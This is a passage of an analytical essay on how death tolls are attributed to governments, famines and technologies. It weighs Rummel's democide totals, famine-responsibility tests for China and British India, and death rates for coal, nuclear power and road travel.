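The colonial deaths also complicate the Power Principle, because Britain and France had elected governments at home. If even a fifth of the 50 million were attributed to democracies, the democracies' total would rise from 2 million to 12 million. Rummel answered that Leopold had absolute power in the Congo, and that colonial offices elsewhere worked in secret, like small dictatorships inside democracies. His answer is persuasive for Leopold, because Belgium's parliament didn't control the Congo until 1908. His argument about the other colonies has the same weakness as his answer about bombing.

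### Six times as many as combat

Rummel often said that governments had murdered about six times as many people as died in combat. With his 34.0 million battle dead, the 1994 total gives a ratio of 5 to 1, or 5.8 to 1 if only international wars count. Adding the Chinese famine to the 174 million raises it to 6.2. The final total would make it 7.7, although he went on saying six. (The battle deaths also stop in the 1980s, while the later democide totals run to 1999.)

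The ratio rose by half without any change in the number of soldiers killed. Democide also includes deaths from hunger and disease that governments caused, while the battle figure excludes such deaths when wars caused them. CEPR's comparison of sanctions with war may be unfair for the same reason. Rummel's data don't support a figure as exact as "six times", but they do suggest that governments killed more unarmed people than battles killed soldiers, and this would hold even if his totals contained large errors.

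### Harff on the high figures

Barbara Harff, a political scientist who built one of the main datasets on genocide, complained in a 1996 review of Rummel's book that his numbers "almost always are skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". In *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017), she repeated the charge but defended him against much of the criticism from country specialists.

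She argues in her defence that anyone comparing some 190 countries has to rely on other people's estimates, and that specialists often can't do better. Some massacres have no case studies, or only poor ones, and colonial officials kept few records of births and deaths. She thinks the most anyone can do is ask for advice about missing cases and publish ranges, as Rummel did. Her experience with Cambodia had made her wary of experts. She had used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million killed, then lowered them after finding a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. She also came to think that some of the scholars she and Rummel had both relied on had begun as apologists for the Khmer Rouge.

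Rummel's middle figures are generally well below the top of his own ranges. For China, his figure of 35.2 million is well below the range's halfway point of about 54 million. For killings before 1900, he chose 133 million from a range of 89 to 260 million. Cambodia is a partial exception, where he chose 2 million from a range of 600,000 to 3 million. If his figures are too high, the main reason is probably the estimates he collected, and choosing lower figures from them would only partly fix the problem.

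Harff says that researchers looking for patterns don't need absolute precision. That is right if the errors are random, because a study can then show that dictatorships kill more than democracies even if every toll is wrong by half. But a headline total adds up all the errors, including any consistent bias. If Cold War writers exaggerated killings by communist regimes in particular, the pattern would also be partly an artefact.

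She is less sympathetic to Rummel's explanation, arguing that power permits mass killing but isn't its root cause. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989 and 1990, when military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party. Many of the largest death tolls came from regimes trying to remake society to fit an ideology. But her own statistical work found that, when other risk factors were present, state failure was three and a half times more likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder under autocracy than under democracy.

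Harff also writes that, as far as she knows, Rummel never tested his basic thesis. This seems unfair, since his companion volume of statistics reports several multivariate analyses, whether or not they were good enough. Her result and his totals both support the view that unchecked power makes mass killing more likely, but Harff and Rummel disagree about how much else is needed.

### Dulić on Yugoslavia

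Rummel attributed about 1.07 million deaths to Tito's communist regime in Yugoslavia. His chapter *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide* presents the estimates behind his Yugoslav figures. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) examined the sources for these estimates and concluded that they consisted largely of hearsay and unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. He then traced how these claims had influenced Rummel's middle estimates.

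Rummel had anticipated part of this complaint. He admits in his book that he listed sources that "no self-respecting scholar would normally list", and says he used them to find the highest and lowest claims, without believing them. This is a fair defence of the range, since an extreme claim only widens it and readers can see that it is wide, but it does little to defend the middle figure if, as Dulić argued, the extreme claims pulled that figure upwards.

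Rummel objected to the article, and Dulić (2004), in *A Reply to Rummel*, answered that Rummel had avoided the central issue of source criticism. Dulić also thought the case might have wider implications, because Rummel used the same method everywhere. Removing Tito's regime would lower the 1994 world total by less than 1 per cent, but the same fault in the Soviet figures would affect it far more.

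### The Soviet totals

Rummel attributed 42.7 million deaths of Soviet citizens to Stalin's rule. Most scholars who have since worked in the state archives estimate that Stalin's regime killed between 6 and 9 million people. Differences in definition can't explain much of this gap, because the archival estimates also count deaths from executions, camps and famine.

Critics compared Rummel's total of 42.7 million with an older, widely quoted figure of 20 million from the historian Robert Conquest. Rummel replied that Conquest's figure left out many executions, deportations and camp deaths. He also doubted that even complete archives could settle the number, since governments don't record all their murders. Both points are reasonable, but they don't justify his total. Unrecorded killings might raise an archival estimate of 9 million considerably. To reach 42.7 million, though, Stalin's officials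 would have had to kill tens of millions of people missing from the records. The country had fewer than 200 million inhabitants, so losses on that scale should show up in its censuses.

Using 9 million for Stalin would cut Rummel's 1994 world total by about 34 million, to roughly 135 million. It would also move Hitler, with 20.9 million, from far behind Stalin to far ahead. This change in order would come from evidence about how many people died, whereas the order of Mao and Stalin changed because a judgement about intent moved the Chinese famine into democide.

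### Narrower counts since 1989

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden publishes a narrower and more current count. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines one-sided violence as the use of armed force against civilians, by a government or a formally organised group, that kills at least 25 people in a year. The data begin in 1989 and come mostly from news reports, supplemented by local media, aid organisations, social media and books. When reports disagree and neither is clearly more reliable, the researchers normally use the lower figure.

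The threshold of 25 civilians killed applies to each actor in each year. Tanzania's government first entered the data for 2001, when it killed at least 25 civilians, according to UCDP's *Government of Tanzania*. A government that killed 24 civilians every year would never enter. The threshold hardly affects the world total, but it affects which governments appear on the list.

Leaving out famine and prisons makes a much bigger difference. The codebook requires armed force, which rules out starvation, and it also excludes people a government kills in its own custody. On a strict reading, those rules would remove killings inside the Soviet and Nazi camps. Rummel attributes 39.5 million deaths to Soviet camps and forced labour alone.

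Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, the most since the Rwandan genocide in 1994. The main reason was Sudan, where a paramilitary alliance reportedly massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher in Darfur. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, puts the 2024 total at 14,200. According to a summary of the review, governments killed almost 5,900 people in 2025, a notable share of them in violence after Tanzania's election. That figure excludes the Sudanese massacres because non-state groups committed them.

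About 153,000 people died in battles involving states that year. On these figures, combat killed twice as many people as one-sided violence, and about 26 times as many as governments killed in attacks on civilians. This reverses Rummel's ratio, partly because no government in 2025 was killing people on the scale of Hitler's or Stalin's, and partly because the counting rule is different. Rummel counts an army that rules conquered territory as a government, so he would probably have counted the El Fasher massacres as democide. That alone could increase the government total several times over.

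Harff's data on genocide and politicide (the killing of people for their political affiliations) include only victims who belong to a group that the killers are trying to destroy, at least in part. She infers that intent from repeated attacks in a sustained campaign. The legal concept of genocide doesn't depend on the number of dead, and could apply to the killing of a few hundred people if they were a group's leaders. A government that kills at random could murder many more people without meeting the definition.

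A newer database of atrocities is broader in a different way. Its researchers note in The African Mirror's *Atrocities take place in democratic nations as well as autocratic ones* that there is no agreed definition of an atrocity among scholars or in human rights law. In the version published by Scroll.in, they say their method would currently score the United States as committing one, because police killed 1,313 people there in 2025 and the country also violated people's physical rights in other ways. Rummel's rule would exclude anyone who was armed when the police shot them. Police shootings of armed people may also be wrong, but readers learn little from a list that includes both them and El Fasher unless it also gives the number of dead.

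### Definition or evidence

Rummel's tables show how much the death toll depends on the definition. Of the 169.2 million deaths he attributed to democide, he classed 38.6 million as genocide, so a reader who accepts all his estimates but counts only genocide gets less than a quarter of the total. For Nazi Germany, he gives 5.3 million Jewish deaths in the Holocaust, 16.3 million deaths from genocide of all kinds, and 20.9 million from democide. Harff also counts genocide but gives about 5.5 million for Jews, Roma and others killed for belonging to such groups, so two estimates of deaths from genocide can differ by a factor of three.

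The table shows how much each main choice changes the death toll, in millions. The changes are separate and do not all start from the same total.

| Choice | Effect on the total | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Count only genocide in the 1994 data | −131 | Definition |
| Treat the Chinese famine as intentional, using Rummel's own toll | +27 | Judgement about intent |
| Use Chang and Halliday's toll for the famine | +11 | Evidence |
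| Add colonial deaths | +50 | Mostly evidence |
| Use 9 million for Stalin | −34 | Evidence |

The gap between democide and genocide therefore comes mainly from definitions, while most of the growth from 174 to 262 million came from revised estimates. The difference between Rummel's totals and Uppsala's can't be divided this way without first applying one rule to both periods, because the 1994 data end in 1987 and Uppsala's begin in 1989. News-based counts also miss killings that nobody reports, so stricter rules only partly explain their lower totals.

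Under Rummel's definition, a total between 100 and 200 million for the twentieth century looks more defensible than 262 million. Replacing his figure for Stalin with the archival one lowers his 1994 total to about 135 million, and including the Chinese famine at his original estimate of its toll raises it to about 162 million. Some colonial deaths should also be added, but the figures for other regimes may be too high for the same reasons as the Soviet one. The range is wide mostly because deaths from starvation and forced labor are harder to count than executions and harder to attribute to a government's intentions.

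## Famine, empire and deaths from omission

Suppose a government has grain in store and lets a province starve. Many of the victims die of infections they would have survived on a normal diet. Under the but-for test, the government caused their deaths, but so did every foreign state that could have sent food, because the test counts any failure to prevent a death as a cause. Writers who attribute such deaths to one institution need a further test, which they often leave unstated.

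### Four tests for deaths nobody inflicted

The strictest test, intent, counts a death against an institution only if its officials wanted the victims dead. The Nazi ghettos in Poland are close to a pure case. Food in the Łódź ghetto averaged about 1,100 kilocalories per person a day, half of what people need to survive, and starvation and disease killed an estimated 45,000 people there, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine Crimes in World War Two*. Yet some German administrators pressed for more food because they wanted the ghettos to be productive, and historians still disagree about when the larger ghettos became part of a plan to kill everyone in them.

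Foreseeability is a looser test, met when officials knew or should have known that their policy would cause the deaths, even if they didn't want them. Rummel applied a similar test when he moved the Chinese famine into democide. Under a third test, ability to prevent, all that matters is whether the institution could have relieved the hunger, regardless of who caused it.

The last test, departure from a fair baseline, compares actual deaths with the number expected under an arrangement the writer considers fair or normal, such as an equal division of the world's wealth. It applies even if no official decided anything. It also produces a death toll by itself, as in the studies of sanctions and aid cuts, whereas tests of intent, knowledge or ability only sort deaths that someone has already counted.

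In a hypothetical colony, 100,000 more people die in a drought year than in the year before. The governor doesn't intend any of these deaths. He receives reports of famine after the first 30,000, but keeps exporting grain that would have saved 60,000 people. Before the drought, heavy taxes had made the colony so poor that 20,000 people a year were dying of hunger. The governor's toll is zero if we count only the deaths he intended, 70,000 if we count those he could have foreseen, 60,000 if we count those he could have prevented by keeping the grain, and 120,000 if we compare the drought year with a baseline without those taxes.

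### De Waal's classification of famines

Alex de Waal, who leads research on mass starvation at the World Peace Foundation, sorts famines by the four degrees that the legal scholar David Marcus proposed in 2003. In a first-degree famine crime, a government starves people to destroy them. In the second degree, it continues a policy that it knows is causing famine. In the third, it has the means to help but is indifferent. In the fourth, which isn't a crime, it is too weak or incompetent to cope with a drought or a jump in prices. Africa at LSE (2018) uses the same scale and describes the second degree, recklessness, as the most prominent in recent times.

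The foundation's dataset lists famines since 1870 that killed an estimated 100,000 people or more. In *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex*, De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025) explain that they record the proximate, underlying and contributory causes of each famine and classify the role of political intent separately. This separation is sensible because readers can accept the listed causes even if they disagree with the classification of intent.

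The number of famine deaths attributed to politics depends heavily on the test used. Only eight of the 89 famines count as genocidal. But de Waal considers political agency the overwhelming cause of three quarters of famines and three quarters of famine deaths, according to Tufts Now's *A new book by a Fletcher research professor details the history—and future* (2018). The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that all great famines between 1870 and 2022 killed about 140 million people.

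De Waal also ranks the people responsible, in the World Peace Foundation's *Who is the World's Greatest Famine Criminal?* Mao Zedong comes first by about 25 million deaths. Mao, Hitler, Stalin, Leopold II and Pol Pot together account for 53 million. Adding leaders who presided over famines without deliberately creating them, such as Winston Churchill in Bengal, brings the total to 80 million deaths under fourteen men. When de Waal ranks regimes instead, the British Empire rises to third place, because its famines happened under many governments and a ranking of leaders divides those deaths among many leaders.

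For famines with shared responsibility, de Waal assigns half the deaths to each party. This avoids double counting but is only a convention. If two armies besieged a city from opposite sides and neither could have starved it alone, each would have caused all the deaths under the but-for test.

### Estimating the Chinese famine

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly. The government merged farms into communes, moved millions of peasants into steelmaking, and took grain based on greatly exaggerated harvest reports. Most estimates of the resulting deaths lie between 15 and 46 million, although the full range is 3.5 to 55 million. *The Great Leap Forward and the Famine*, a guide to the research, dates the start of serious demographic work to the release of the 1982 census.

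The simplest method uses China's official death rates, which rose from 10.8 per 1,000 people in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. In a population of about 660 million, that increase amounts to nearly 10 million extra deaths in 1960 alone. The demographer Judith Banister calculated that the official rates for 1958 to 1961 imply over 15 million extra deaths.

Those rates are too low because local registers missed many deaths. Demographers reconstruct the population from censuses and a later survey that asked women about the children they had borne. Hardly anyone could leave China, so anyone alive at the 1953 census or born after it who was missing by the 1964 census had almost certainly died. Researchers spread these deaths over the years between the censuses and subtract the number expected without the famine. Correcting the registers for 1957 raises the baseline and so lowers the excess, while correcting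 them for the famine years raises the excess. Banister's corrections doubled the total to 30 million.

Another method projects the population's earlier growth forward. The Cato Institute's *There’s a mystery in China that’s decades old* uses a trend line that reaches 711 million people by 1962, about 52 million more than the official figure. Some of those 52 million were never born, so the economist Mao Yushi, who uses this method, subtracts 16 million for them and gets 36 million deaths.

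The highest figures come mostly from party archives. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates at least 45 million deaths and Yu Xiguang 55 million. The sociologist Andrew Walder objects that population data by age don't support Dikötter's total. At the other extreme, the mathematician Sun Jingxian estimates about 3.7 million, arguing that most of the apparent population loss came from migrants whom officials had registered twice or failed to register. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward* argues that nobody can authenticate figures that the government kept for twenty years, and that the estimate of 30 million depends on extrapolation from old censuses.

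Possible double registration is a good reason for wide intervals, but it would mainly distort the household registers, and women's answers about their own children don't depend on those. A death toll between the low 20 millions and the mid-30 millions looks most defensible.

### Who is responsible for the Chinese famine?

Few of these deaths meet the test of intent. De Waal writes that Mao caused the famine but didn't organise it to kill people, at least not on a large scale. The main exceptions are people whom officials beat or tortured to death, at least 2.5 million by Dikötter's estimate.

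Whether Mao could have foreseen the deaths depends on the date. Early in the famine, local officials hid the starvation and he didn't know its full extent. But he made honest reporting dangerous, so his ignorance is a weak excuse. After Zhang Kaifan, a deputy governor of Anhui province, heard rumours of famine and opposed local policies, Mao labelled him a member of an "anti-Party" clique, and Zhang lost his post. Well over half the excess deaths in the official figures came in 1960, after that purge.

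Most of the deaths also seem to have been preventable. State granaries held about 12.7 billion jin of grain in 1960, a quarter of what Beijing thought they held. A jin is half a kilogram, so at one jin per person a day, this grain would have fed 35 million people for a year, although the cities needed some of it. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the countryside still had enough food to avoid famine after the state took its share. The food was badly distributed, and areas that grew more had more deaths.

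Some officials and researchers assign shares of the famine to nature and to policy. Liu Shaoqi, then China's president, attributed 30 per cent to natural disasters and 70 per cent to human error. Daniel Houser and colleagues estimated 15.4 million excess deaths and attributed 69 per cent of them to national policies. Shares like these can mislead because the same death can have more than one cause, as Rothman and Greenland pointed out. If a drought was deadly only because the state had already taken the grain, the same deaths are attributable to both the drought and the state.

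### British India and the choice of baseline

The most widely quoted estimate of deaths under colonial rule comes from Sullivan and Hickel's *How British Colonialism Killed 100 Million Indians in 40 Years* (2022). According to colonial census data, India's death rate rose from 37.2 per 1,000 in the 1880s to 44.2 in the 1910s. Taking the 1880s rate as normal, Sullivan and Hickel estimated about 50 million excess deaths from 1891 to 1920. But they argued that British rule had already impoverished India by 1880, so they also made an estimate that assumed an uncolonised India would have had the death rate of 16th- and 17th-century England, about 27.2 per 1,000. This gave 165 million excess deaths from 1881 to 1920.

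The two baselines differ by 10 deaths per 1,000 people a year. Over 40 years, in a population of about 285 million, that is 114 million deaths, almost exactly the gap between the totals. The larger total therefore depends on an assumption about how Indians would have lived without the empire and adds no evidence about how many died. The 100 million in the headline is a round number between the two totals.

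The economic historian Tirthankar Roy challenged these claims on Twitter. Hickel and Sullivan report in their reply, *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, that Roy accepted the scale of the deaths but denied that British rule caused them. Roy pointed to the monsoon in the Deccan, in southern India, and asked why the north had escaped if colonialism was to blame. He also argued that the colonial government learned from its mistakes after 1900, and that famines had been just as bad under the Mughal emperors.

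Sullivan and Hickel have a good answer about the north. Its death rate rose from 41.2 per 1,000 in the 1890s to 47.6 in the 1900s and was higher than the south's in both decades. Their estimate also covers deaths from all causes throughout India, including those outside famines.

Their answer about the Mughals is weaker. They say, correctly, that earlier famines wouldn't clear Britain of blame for later ones. But if Mughal India had a death rate near 37 per 1,000, the lower baseline is unjustified and the total returns to about 50 million. They cite research showing that real wages fell by 23 per cent between 1595 and 1961. This is evidence that Indians became poorer, but not that they had once died at English rates, since India had more malaria and other tropical diseases.

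Even the 50 million includes deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic. Hickel cites the historian Mike Davis, who attributes unusually high death rates in northern and western India, and some 20 million deaths, to malnutrition caused by British grain requisitions. Hunger probably made the disease deadlier, but influenza also killed many people in uncolonised countries, so some of those 20 million would have died anyway.

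Much of the best evidence for blaming British officials concerns particular famines. Viceroy Lytton banned private charity during the famine of 1876 to 1878 and threatened to imprison people who gave out food, and India exported record quantities of grain during the famines of the late nineteenth century. Many of those famine deaths were foreseeable and preventable. However, the 1876 famine ended before the period that Sullivan and Hickel's estimate covers. It is also much harder to show that the government could have prevented most deaths in ordinary years, when infections killed huge numbers in nearly every poor country.

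### Sen's comparison of China and India

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen used China's death rate, then about 7 per 1,000, as a baseline for independent India's, which was about 12. For India's 781 million people in 1986, the difference amounted to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in its famine.

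Sen also argued that India had avoided major famines since independence because a free press and opposition parties would have punished a government that let one happen. China had neither, so its disastrous policies continued for three years. But India's press did much less to reduce ordinary malnutrition, which is rarely news.

By the baseline test, India's elected governments had a larger death toll than the Chinese famine. Nobody intended these deaths, but China's lower death rate suggests that many were preventable, and officials could have seen them in their own statistics. People who attribute the famine to communism rarely attribute the Indian deaths to democracy or capitalism.

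The comparison also raises the question of whether lives saved should offset lives lost. If China's public health programmes saved more people than the famine killed, a net count would show that Mao's government saved lives overall. Most people would reject that way of judging it, just as they would still convict a doctor who had saved a hundred patients and poisoned one. But they would then have to judge the British Empire the same way, without subtracting any deaths that its railways or vaccines prevented.

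### The Black Book of Communism

*The Black Book of Communism*, a collection of essays by eleven historians, appeared in France in 1997. Its editor, Stéphane Courtois, wrote in the introduction that communist regimes had committed crimes involving about 100 million people, compared with about 25 million for the Nazis. *Red, the colour of stars and blood* (Davenport, 1998) reports that the book attributes 65 million deaths to Mao.

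Two of the main contributors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, objected in Le Monde (1997). They called the total unjustified and said it contradicted their own chapters, which implied 65 to 93 million. They argued that the famines of 1921–22, 1932–33 and 1959–61 accounted for at least half of the victims. They blamed the famines on dogma, predatory grain seizures, negligence and contempt for ordinary people, and distinguished them from executions, where the intent to exterminate was beyond dispute.

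Courtois told Davenport that his co-authors had seen four drafts of his introduction and conclusion and attended 15 meetings, and had lost their nerve only when the book was about to appear. That may explain why they objected so late, but it doesn't address their calculations. Removing the famines from the count would leave at most about 32 to 47 million deaths.

Another critic in the same issue of Le Monde, the historian Lilly Marcou, accused Werth of contradicting himself. She wrote that he had once estimated 2 million deaths for Stalin's terror, for the period 1934 to 1953, and now gave 20 million. The earlier period leaves out the civil war and both Soviet famines on Werth and Margolin's list, so at least part of the discrepancy comes from a difference in what he was counting.

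Jacobin's *The Black Book of Communism Is a Shoddy Work of History* (2025) notes that the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington still puts communism's death toll at over 100 million, although the figure is disputed. Critics on the left responded with their own totals for the victims of imperialism and global capitalism. The National Interest's *The Arithmetic of Atrocity* describes these lists and considers the whole approach misguided.

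### Structural violence

The broadest totals come from research on structural violence, which is harm caused by unjust social and economic systems without anyone directly inflicting it. *An Empirical Table of Structural Violence* (Kohler and Alcock, 1976) estimated how many people die each year because wealth is unequally divided between countries. The Context Institute explains the method and repeats it with 1979 data.

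Life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries and levels off among rich ones. On the 1979 curve, the world's average income corresponded to a life expectancy of 70 years, which is the baseline for a world where every country is equally rich. Dividing a country's population by its life expectancy gives a rough number of deaths per year. India had 677 million people and a life expectancy of 52, which implies 13 million deaths. A life expectancy of 70 would imply 9.7 million, so inequality accounts for the other 3.3 million.

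Deaths from structural violence in all countries add up to 14 million for 1965 and 11 million for 1979, or 60 times the average number of battle deaths per year. At that rate, the total would exceed the Black Book's 100 million in under a decade.

The estimate has two serious weaknesses. Dividing population by life expectancy gives an accurate number of deaths only if the population is stable, and India's was young and growing, so fewer people died than the formula implies. The method also assumes that a country given an average income would soon have an average life expectancy. This assumption can fail, since some oil exporters had high incomes but low life expectancy.

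### Applying one rule to both sides

Sullivan and Hickel claim that British policies in India killed more people than all the famines in the Soviet Union, Maoist China and North Korea combined. This compares deaths from every cause in India with famine deaths alone in the communist countries. Their estimate of 165 million excess deaths in India counts only deaths above a rate of 27.2 per 1,000. China's official death rate in 1960, the worst year of the famine, was 25.4, so by the same rule the official figures would show no excess deaths. Banister's corrected rates would show some, but far fewer than 30 million.

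Estimates for China's famine usually count deaths above the earlier death rate. The same method gives 50 million deaths in India over 30 years, or about 6 per 1,000 people a year. China's 30 million deaths over four years come to about 11 per 1,000 a year. By this measure, the Chinese famine was about twice as intense, but India's crisis lasted much longer and killed more people.

Courtois's comparison has a similar fault. His communist total includes deaths from famines that resulted from reckless policies. By the same rule, the Nazi total would include everyone who died because Hitler started a war in Europe, and it would be far above 25 million.

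Structural violence is a poor measure of capitalism's victims because it includes people in communist countries. By Kohler and Alcock's formula, about 1.3 million of the 11 million deaths from structural violence in 1979 were in China. The Context Institute attributes three quarters of the fall in deaths since 1965 to China, which implies that roughly 3.5 million of the 14 million deaths in 1965 were there.

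| Test | Chinese famine | British India, 1881–1920 | Global inequality, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Perhaps 2.5 million deaths, from beatings and torture | Very few | None |
| Foreseeability | Most deaths from late 1959 | Many famine deaths | Nearly all |
| Ability to prevent | Most deaths | Many famine deaths, fewer in ordinary years | Many, but not by any single government |
| Fair baseline | About 30 million | 50 or 165 million | 11 million a year |

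The strongest accusations concern deaths that pass several tests. Examples are a peasant who starved near a full granary in 1960 and an Indian villager who starved while officials exported grain. Accusations over such deaths do not depend on the totals in the table being correct.

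## Attributing deaths to technologies and to medical care

A count of deaths from a technology depends on which deaths are included and whether prevented deaths are subtracted, rather than on intent. Suppose a coal-fired power station runs for 40 years. An explosion kills 2 of its workers, accidents in the mines that supply it kill 30 people, and its smoke kills 400 people living nearby. Its electricity also replaces smoky indoor stoves that would have killed 600.

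The station's toll is 2 if we count only accidents on the site, 32 if we include the supply chain, and 432 if we also include deaths from routine use. These gross counts ignore any lives a technology saves. A net count subtracts those lives, and it shows that the station saved 168 more people than it killed. Comparing the station with others also requires a denominator, because a bigger station could kill more people each year but fewer per unit of electricity. The 432 deaths come to about 11 a year, or 4.3 per terawatt-hour (TWh) if the station generated 100 TWh in its lifetime.

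### Road deaths

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). This count leaves out deaths from breathing exhaust fumes, and it doesn't subtract the lives saved because an ambulance arrived in time.

The 21 per cent in the title is the fall in deaths relative to population since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9 per cent, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*, because the population grew. Associated Press' *Road deaths declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026) reported the 21 per cent as a fall in the number of deaths. Deaths per vehicle must have fallen even further, since the world added more than a billion motor vehicles.

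The denominator matters even more when comparing countries. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60 per cent of the vehicles. Deaths per vehicle are therefore nearly eight times as high there as in rich countries. Low- and middle-income countries also have about 84 per cent of the world's people, so their deaths per person are only about twice as high.

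None of these figures shows what caused the crashes, and as in Tempe, there are usually several possible causes. If a van pulls out at a junction on a fast road and kills a speeding motorcyclist who isn't wearing a helmet, a police officer will probably record the van driver's mistake as the cause, while an engineer might blame the junction.

For decades, road safety campaigns in the United States concentrated on drivers. In 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed the design of cars, and the next year Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new ones. Seat belts soon became compulsory equipment, and the law now addressed the car designs that made drivers' mistakes fatal as well as the mistakes themselves.

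The "safe system" approach, which UN member states endorsed in July 2026, extends this idea to roads and speed limits. Planners assume that people will always make mistakes and try to keep the resulting crashes survivable. This need not excuse dangerous drivers, because a government can build safer junctions and still prosecute drunk drivers. WHO recommends acting on both road design and impaired driving.

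### Chernobyl and the linear no-threshold model

The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station caused 32 immediate deaths, 3 from the explosion itself and 29 from acute radiation sickness, according to *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale, 2026). Gale, a doctor who treated the victims, also reports about 7,000 extra thyroid cancers among people who were children or adolescents at the time, but fewer than 10 deaths from these cancers.

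The larger Chernobyl death tolls are projections. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths, although scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 to radiation by then. A WHO report the following year projected up to 9,000 cancer deaths, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. The higher figure includes deaths among several million people in less contaminated areas.

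Such projections usually rely on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is completely safe. Researchers multiply the average dose by the number of people to get the collective dose, then multiply that by the risk per unit of dose.

*Cancers after Chornobyl* describes 360,700 people in contaminated parts of Ukraine whose average external radiation dose was 22.4 millisieverts (0.0224 sieverts). A common estimate of the risk of fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert.

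360,700 people × 0.0224 sieverts ≈ 8,080 person-sieverts

8,080 person-sieverts × 0.05 ≈ 404 deaths

Nobody could identify those 404 people, and Gale calls projections of this kind "fundamentally unverifiable". The national registry recorded 26,979 cancers in this group. Researchers found no overall excess of solid cancers, although thyroid cancer was clearly more common than expected (450 cases compared with 347.5). The projected deaths equal only 1.5 per cent of the recorded cancers, so a small error in the baseline could hide them. The data are compatible with far fewer deaths, or none.

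In this model, a collective dose of 8,080 person-sieverts causes 404 deaths, whether it comes from large doses to a few people or tiny doses to many. A dose of 0.1 millisieverts is roughly what a person gets from natural sources in two weeks. If each of the roughly 6.6 billion people in the Northern Hemisphere received that much extra, the collective dose would be 660,000 person-sieverts, which implies 33,000 deaths.

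Many of the higher figures for Chernobyl arise this way. *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006) used a worldwide collective dose of about 600,000 person-sieverts to predict 30,000 to 60,000 cancer deaths. A Green member of the European Parliament commissioned the report. According to the Health Physics Society (2006), the director of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear power, set up the expert panel behind the figure of 4,000.

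Both sides had a stake in the answer, but they disagreed largely about whom to include. Anyone who uses the linear model for Ukrainian villagers has no principled reason to ignore smaller doses in Germany, although the calculation becomes more speculative as doses shrink. Much of the evidence comes from atomic bomb survivors, who received their doses all at once, whereas most people exposed after Chernobyl received theirs over decades. Gale reports that most scientists accept the model, and that there is little data to support the rival claim that small doses are beneficial.

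The assumption also affects regulation. US nuclear facilities have had to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" even when it is already below the legal limit. This rule comes from the linear model (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping the rule while keeping the limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). If the change raises doses and the model is right, some people will die of cancers that nobody can trace to the change.

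### Nuclear power and coal

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives death rates of 24.6 per TWh for coal and about 0.03 for nuclear power. One TWh is roughly the electricity that 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Most of the coal deaths come from air pollution during routine operation. The nuclear rate is the sum of 433 deaths attributed to the Chernobyl accident and 2,314 to the 2011 Fukushima accident, divided by the 96,876 TWh that nuclear plants generated from 1965 to 2021.

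The Fukushima deaths make up 84 per cent of the nuclear total. Nearly all of them were due to the evacuation, which was especially dangerous for frail people in hospitals and care homes. We could attribute the evacuation deaths to nuclear power, to the tsunami that disabled the plant, or to the officials who ordered people to leave.

The comparison is also unfair to coal. Coal's total includes deaths among people who breathed fairly small amounts of pollution and whom researchers can't identify, while the nuclear total leaves out most of the equivalent deaths projected for Chernobyl. The table adds those deaths and keeps the 2,314 for Fukushima.

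| Deaths assumed for Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per TWh | Coal's rate compared with nuclear's |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 | 870 times as high |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 380 times as high |
| 9,000 | 0.12 | 210 times as high |
| 60,000 | 0.64 | 38 times as high |

Chernobyl would have to have killed about 2.4 million people for nuclear power's death rate to match coal's. The threshold may be even higher, because the coal figure comes from European power stations with good pollution controls. Our World in Data suggests that coal's worldwide rate could be four to nine times higher. The choice of attribution rule therefore greatly changes how much deadlier coal appears than nuclear power, but doesn't change their order.

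Past rates can still mislead when rare disasters cause most of the deaths. Hydropower has caused 1.3 deaths per TWh since 1965, but the rate would be 0.04 without the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed about 171,000 people. An earlier estimate missed that disaster because it only counted deaths from 1990 onward. Nuclear power's record likewise can't include a disaster that hasn't happened, and Gale thinks its greatest dangers are attacks on reactors and the use of civilian plants to make weapons material.

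The supply chain adds more uncertainty. Gale cites an estimate of 10,000 deaths a year in coal mining, or about one per TWh of coal power, although some of that coal goes to steelworks. The database behind the solar figure includes a water tank rupture at a solar factory, and it isn't clear whether that accident should be counted against solar power. When a technology causes so few deaths, a handful of such decisions can change its rank, so the small differences between nuclear, wind and solar mean very little.

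A net count could give nuclear power a negative death toll, and Our World in Data argues that it has saved lives by displacing fossil fuels. The number of lives saved depends on what people would have built instead. Generating the same 96,876 TWh from coal would have killed about 2.4 million people at the European rate, while gas, at about 3 deaths per TWh, would have killed roughly 290,000.

### Medical error as the third leading cause of death

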